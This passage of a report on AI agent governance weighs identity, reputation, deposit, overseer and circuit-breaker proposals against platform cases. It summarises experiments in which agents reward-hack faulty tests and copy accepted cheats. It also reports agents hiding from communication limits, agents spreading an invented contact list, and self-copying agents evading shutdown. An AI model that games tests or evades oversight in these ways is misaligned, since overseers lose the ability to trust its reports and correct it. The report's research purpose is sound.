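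They expect any single measure to fail sometimes, so the plan works only if the layers tend to fail for different reasons. They also acknowledge a "leakage problem". A market for agents is useful only if it affects the outside world, but every connection to the outside is another way for harm to escape.

Reid and colleagues classify systems by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations agree on common rules. Open environments have no shared authority, and an organisation should assume that any agent it meets may be hostile. At each step, an individual organisation has fewer controls available. A site can fit two of these categories at once. Wikipedia's approved bots work under something like federated governance, but TomWikiAssist's operator never applied for approval, so for that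 agent the site was closer to an open environment.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* proposes a research programme rather than specific controls. It defines an agent society by four properties: agents with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and large-scale interaction over time. It argues that safety depends on the institutions agents operate in as well as on the models, and that researchers should vary the rules and measure what changes. Moltbook has the scale, but the paper finds only limited evidence of autonomy or individual objectives there.

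The table compares five of the proposed measures with the closest platform case.

| Measure | Closest case | What the case suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity tied to a legal owner | Wikipedia's approved bots | Supports having an operator whom others can reach, but is silent on legal names |
| Reputation that resists manipulation | Ratings in the ERC-8004 registry | Counts against ratings that anyone can submit |
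| Forfeitable deposits | Money that banks held back from spam sellers | Gives partial support |
| Automated overseers | ClueBot NG on Wikipedia | Supports them for obvious abuse, but is silent on subtle misconduct |
| Rules enforced by the platform | Blocks on Wikipedia and caps on Moltbook | Supports blocks, but is inconclusive on caps |

### Identities tied to a legal owner

Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have an unforgeable cryptographic identifier in a central directory. The market would check the legal identity of the agent's owner before admitting the agent, and would do the same for any agents it helped create. Reid and colleagues point out that a rating system could then disregard endorsements from several accounts with the same owner.

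Wikipedia shows why it helps if people can contact a bot's operator. CyberBot II's operator switched it off soon after learning that it was damaging references. But Wikipedia's editors can use pseudonyms, so this is evidence that having a responsive operator helps, not that verifying the operator's legal name does.

The market in fake accounts offers a little evidence that legal identity checks raise their price. Verifying one cost almost $5 in Japan, where buying a SIM card requires photo ID. At that price, an account that earns $1 loses money even if the platform never removes it. The ID check explains only part of the price, because SIM cards themselves also cost more in Japan.

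A closed market can refuse agents without a verified owner, but a public wiki can't easily do the same because an agent may pass for one of the anonymous people the wiki welcomes. Reid and colleagues add that nobody yet issues identities that agents everywhere would recognise. They compare this to the gap Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. Withdrawing an identity is also hard when no central service can notify everyone who might rely on it. Identities that expire quickly reduce this problem but don't suit agents that run for months.

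Even with a perfect identity system, a site learns only whom to block or contact. If OpenAI's agents had identified themselves, the Wikimedia Foundation would have had much less to investigate, but it would still have had to block them or serve their millions of requests.

### Reputation and the shortage of criticism

In the market that Tomašev and colleagues describe, an agent that betrayed trust would quickly lose its credentials and access to its deposit. Software would also search for groups of supposedly independent agents that pay each other in circles.

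This requires a reputation score that reflects real conduct, and the ERC-8004 registry is strong evidence against letting anyone submit ratings. On the Base blockchain, 87% of rated agents had no valid feedback left after researchers removed ratings from suspected Sybil accounts. Anduin and AgentValve are better designs, but their creators tested them against simulated attackers.

Too little criticism can distort an agent's reputation, as fake praise does. Reid and colleagues warn that language models tend to give praise more weight than criticism when they summarise what others have said about an agent. They want rating systems to reward negative reports, and wrote in August 2026 that no system in use both did this and resisted Sybil attacks. The near absence of downvotes on Moltbook fits their concern.

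The closest test of encouraging criticism came in 2019, when Steemit introduced free downvotes. Bots cast fewer upvotes afterwards, but users retaliated against each other more. Steemit changed other rules on the same day, so it is uncertain whether free downvotes caused either change. Paying for negative reports could also attract false ones, particularly from an agent's competitors.

### Deposits that an agent can lose

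Tomašev and colleagues would require an agent to deposit money before taking on a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to whoever it had harmed or to an insurance pool.

A deposit can deter abuse that the platform detects too late to prevent. Suppose, as before, that a fake account costs $0.10 and earns $1, but that it always earns the money before the platform reacts. Removing the account afterwards costs its operator nothing. Now suppose the platform holds a deposit of D for five weeks and catches a share d of the fake accounts in that time. The operator's average profit per account is

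1 − 0.10 − dD

X removed 82% of the fake accounts in one study within five weeks. At that rate, a deposit of more than about $1.10 ($0.90 / 0.82) would make the accounts unprofitable. Honest users would get their deposits back, but if X wrongly removed 1% of them, they would lose about a cent each on average.

However, the deposit has to grow with the potential gain from fraud. Deterring a $1,000 fraud would take a deposit of about $1,220, which many small operators could not afford to lock up.

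The money banks withheld from spam sellers worked in a similar way. The risk of losing it made changing banks expensive, but most sellers still found another. Sellers of pirated software did worse, probably because the complaints against them never stopped.

A power to confiscate can be misused. In 2020, Steem's witnesses used theirs to take tokens from many of their opponents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over the market's controls and use them against others. An independent overseer would help only if the people who could replace it were also independent.

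### Automated overseers

Agents can act much faster than people can review their actions, so all three proposals allow automated checks. For instance, Tomašev and colleagues would use AI judges to decide whether an agent had completed a task properly, while trained people supervised the market as a whole.

ClueBot NG is good evidence that software can remove obvious abuse for years at an error rate that a community accepts. But its mistakes are easy to correct, because an editor can usually make the same edit again. In the earlier example with 5% vandalism, about one in 22 of its reverts was wrong. An AI judge with the same record would take about one in 22 forfeited deposits from an honest operator, so it would need a serious appeals process.

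Reid and colleagues describe how people who approve hundreds of requests start to do so by reflex, and can lose the skill to judge them over time. They therefore recommend limiting each reviewer's workload and planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest reserving some decisions for people so that they stay in practice. The ClueBot NG outages support this suggestion, because volunteers could take over partly because the bot had always left them plenty of vandalism to find.

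Another proposal is to keep the overseer's triggers secret. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to stay just below any fixed limit they know about. Many of Steemit's voters did much the same by waiting until just after the 30-minute penalty period for early votes ended. But secret rules are harder for honest users to follow, and an attacker can still learn a lot about them by experiment, as spammers do when they send test messages to their own accounts.

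### Rules enforced by the platform

A circuit breaker automatically slows or stops activity when it passes a limit. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast. Tomašev and colleagues suggest first raising fees for the agents involved or restricting how often they can act, and pausing the whole market only if necessary. Normal activity would resume once someone had identified the problem and, if needed, contained it.

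Wikipedia's block on TomWikiAssist held because the site's own software enforced it. Moltbook's caps are much weaker evidence, since some accounts evidently exceeded them.

CyberBot II and AnomieBOT reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. A limit of three reverts per page for any pair of bots would have stopped them after at most 45 reverts. It would rarely have interrupted useful work, because in about 94% of cases a reverted bot never reverted back on that page. To catch Mathbot and FrescoBot, which reverted each other over months, the software would have to keep a record of earlier reverts for just as long.

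Tomašev and colleagues also propose a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, to discourage them from flooding one another with requests. Evidence from the ERC-8004 registry suggests that such a tax may be too small. Fake ratings were common there even though a rating on Base cost $0.0027 in fees, or 27% of a typical one-cent payment between agents. Their other proposed charge targets the harm more directly, because an agent would pay more to add data to a shared database if the data mostly repeated what was already there. A similar charge on Moltbook would have made 4,999 copies of one post expensive without affecting most ordinary posts.

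All of these rules apply only within a single platform. After Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist, the agent moved to other sites. Thousands of subreddits acted on BotDefense's shared list, but the project relied on volunteers and closed. Reid and colleagues say that no one has yet organised a way to halt a failure across many platforms, and that an operator who triggered such a halt might lack legal protection for the disruption.

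### Agents that adapt and share a model

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* argues that the members of a high-frequency trading society are the firms, not their programs, because the programs only carry out strategies that people chose. The same is true of most older platform bots, so they are a poorer guide to overseeing AI agents that choose their own strategies. CyberBot II and AnomieBOT made the same opposing edits hundreds of times, and neither tried anything else. Spammers did adapt, but a person usually had to notice that a trick had stopped working and change the program.

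An AI agent can change its approach mid-task. Fortune (2026) reported that when people tried to limit communication between the agents on DseWiki, some agents tried to hide. Such changes leave defenders with less time and possibly less evidence. A spam filter can learn from earlier messages because spammers send the same trick to millions of people, but an agent may use a workaround only once.

Tests of an agent can also go out of date even if the agent doesn't change. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of other agents. Six months later, it may be competing for the same slots with dozens of agents whose strategies it was never tested against.

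A second difference is that an AI overseer may run on the same model as the agents it checks. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Adding a second reviewer gives no extra protection if it has the same blind spots as the first.

Using models from different companies helps, but it can fail when the agents all trust the same shared files. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents running models from different companies share a group chat and files, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, created an empty file whose name suggested it was the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them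 that it wasn't real.

### How cheating spread between agents

Older bots could not learn bad habits from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents do. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The agents ran on six commercial models, with about 80% on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

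Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test. The test might expect 7, for example, when the right answer for some input was 6, so every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to write code specifically to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. A cheating agent might write code that returned 7 for that one input.

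In some experiments the agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Later rounds, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| Later rounds, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |

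The jump from 7% to 33% came from telling teams, in one sentence of their instructions, that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When teams worked without it, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

Most agents still copied a cheat even when the automatic labels marked it as rejected. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised lowered copying only from 96% to 68%. One likely reason is that correct code also failed the faulty test, so the automatic labels marked honest work as rejected too, and agents had little reason to prefer it.

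Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the code and assign the labels. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats (34%) then cheated themselves. That is far below 94% but about five times the rate for agents working alone, though these figures come from separate experiments. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it was checking, so sharing a model doesn't always prevent a reviewer from catching misconduct. But code written to pass a particular test is fairly easy to recognise, and the reviewer might have missed subtler misconduct.

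Vaid suggests that other agents take an accepted cheat as permission to cheat. The cheat also shows them a method that works, which would explain why rejected cheats still spread. If so, hiding a rejected cheat should limit its spread better than labelling it, but Vaid leaves this for future research. The platform record offers little evidence on what happens when rejected examples stay visible, because Reddit's AutoModerator hides the posts it removes and BotDefense banned accounts outright.

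Warnings worked well if they came early. When the record gave the cheat no label, 20% of agents cheated after an honest agent sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule. Once the record had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. In another experiment without labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and nobody's code had an "accepted" label. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

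It also depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere.

These experiments were a hard test of honesty, because honest agents could never pass. Most real tasks have an honest solution, and cheating may spread less when agents can find it. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But the results show that any plan that certifies agents one at a time has a gap. An inspector who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have seen it cheat 7% of the time and might have let it into a market where it would copy almost every accepted cheat. Tomašev and colleagues call for tests of whole groups, and Reid and colleagues want organisations to test their agents together.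 Vaid's results suggest that those tests should include examples of successful cheating.

Starting a new conversation may also reduce cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if its record had been empty.

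### What defenders can still restrict

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. A language model can read every post on a site, compare an agent's explanation with what it did, or attack a system to find weaknesses before anyone else does. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that many interacting agents could be easier to govern than one very capable system. Overseers can observe and restrict what passes between agents, whereas a single model's reasoning is hard to inspect.

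Even a clever agent needs an account, a computer to run on and often a way to pay. Spammers could keep rewording a message, but they couldn't hide the address of the computer that sent it or collect card payments without a bank. Almost all the suspected agent edits on DseWiki came from one company's cloud service, so blocking that service's addresses would have stopped them, at least until the agents found another way to connect.

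This is a strong reply to the claim that adaptable agents make defence hopeless, but it depends on someone controlling the resource and being willing to withhold it. Reid and colleagues discuss the possibility of an agent that copies itself, obtains its own computing power and avoids being shut down by the organisation that deployed it. Limits on spending and on the number of copies would help contain such an agent, but only if its operator had set them in advance.

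### Who should pay

The Wikimedia Foundation argues that AI companies should do more to prevent the harm their agents cause. Greig reported that the foundation's staff increasingly have to "clean up the mess left behind by AI agents", and that the foundation said the burden was falling on "everyone else, including smaller organizations". At a Senate hearing the week before, members of both parties had suggested making AI companies liable for damage caused by their agents.

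On the day of the foundation's statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what the technology offers. His argument leaves open who should pay for the harm. A company could believe that its agents do far more good than harm and still compensate the sites they damage.

The best argument for charging AI companies is that they can often prevent the harm most cheaply. OpenAI could switch off its own agents everywhere at once, while each affected site had to find and remove them separately. If companies don't pay for the harm, they also have less reason to prevent the next incident. Tomašev and colleagues make the same point when they propose that the price of an agent's services include the costs it imposes on others.

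Deciding who should bear the cost is harder when the model's developer isn't the agent's operator, as with TomWikiAssist. Wikipedia's bot policy would hold the operator responsible, which seems fair because the operator chose to run the agent there. But an individual operator may be impossible to find or unable to pay. Making the developer liable instead would give harmed sites someone to sue, but it could lead developers to restrict uses that are mostly harmless.

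Platforms have reasons to pay for some protection themselves. They know best what counts as damage on their own sites, and a simple alert for unusual activity can be cheap. Email providers paid for spam filtering for years before Google and Yahoo set stricter requirements for bulk senders. The two companies could shift some of the cost to senders because almost every sender needed to reach their users. A chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher has no such power over an AI company, so it would need the support of the law or of a standard that larger sites also enforced.

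Reid and colleagues describe cases in which many agents each act reasonably but together cause harm, so there may be no single culprit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents somewhat like a company, which the law can hold liable as a whole, and requiring insurance with higher premiums for riskier agents. Insurers would need good records of past failures to set those premiums, but Reid and colleagues say that organisations don't report many of the failures they discover internally. Axios described similar concern about how little the leading AI companies disclose, while volunteers were doing much of the work of finding affected sites.
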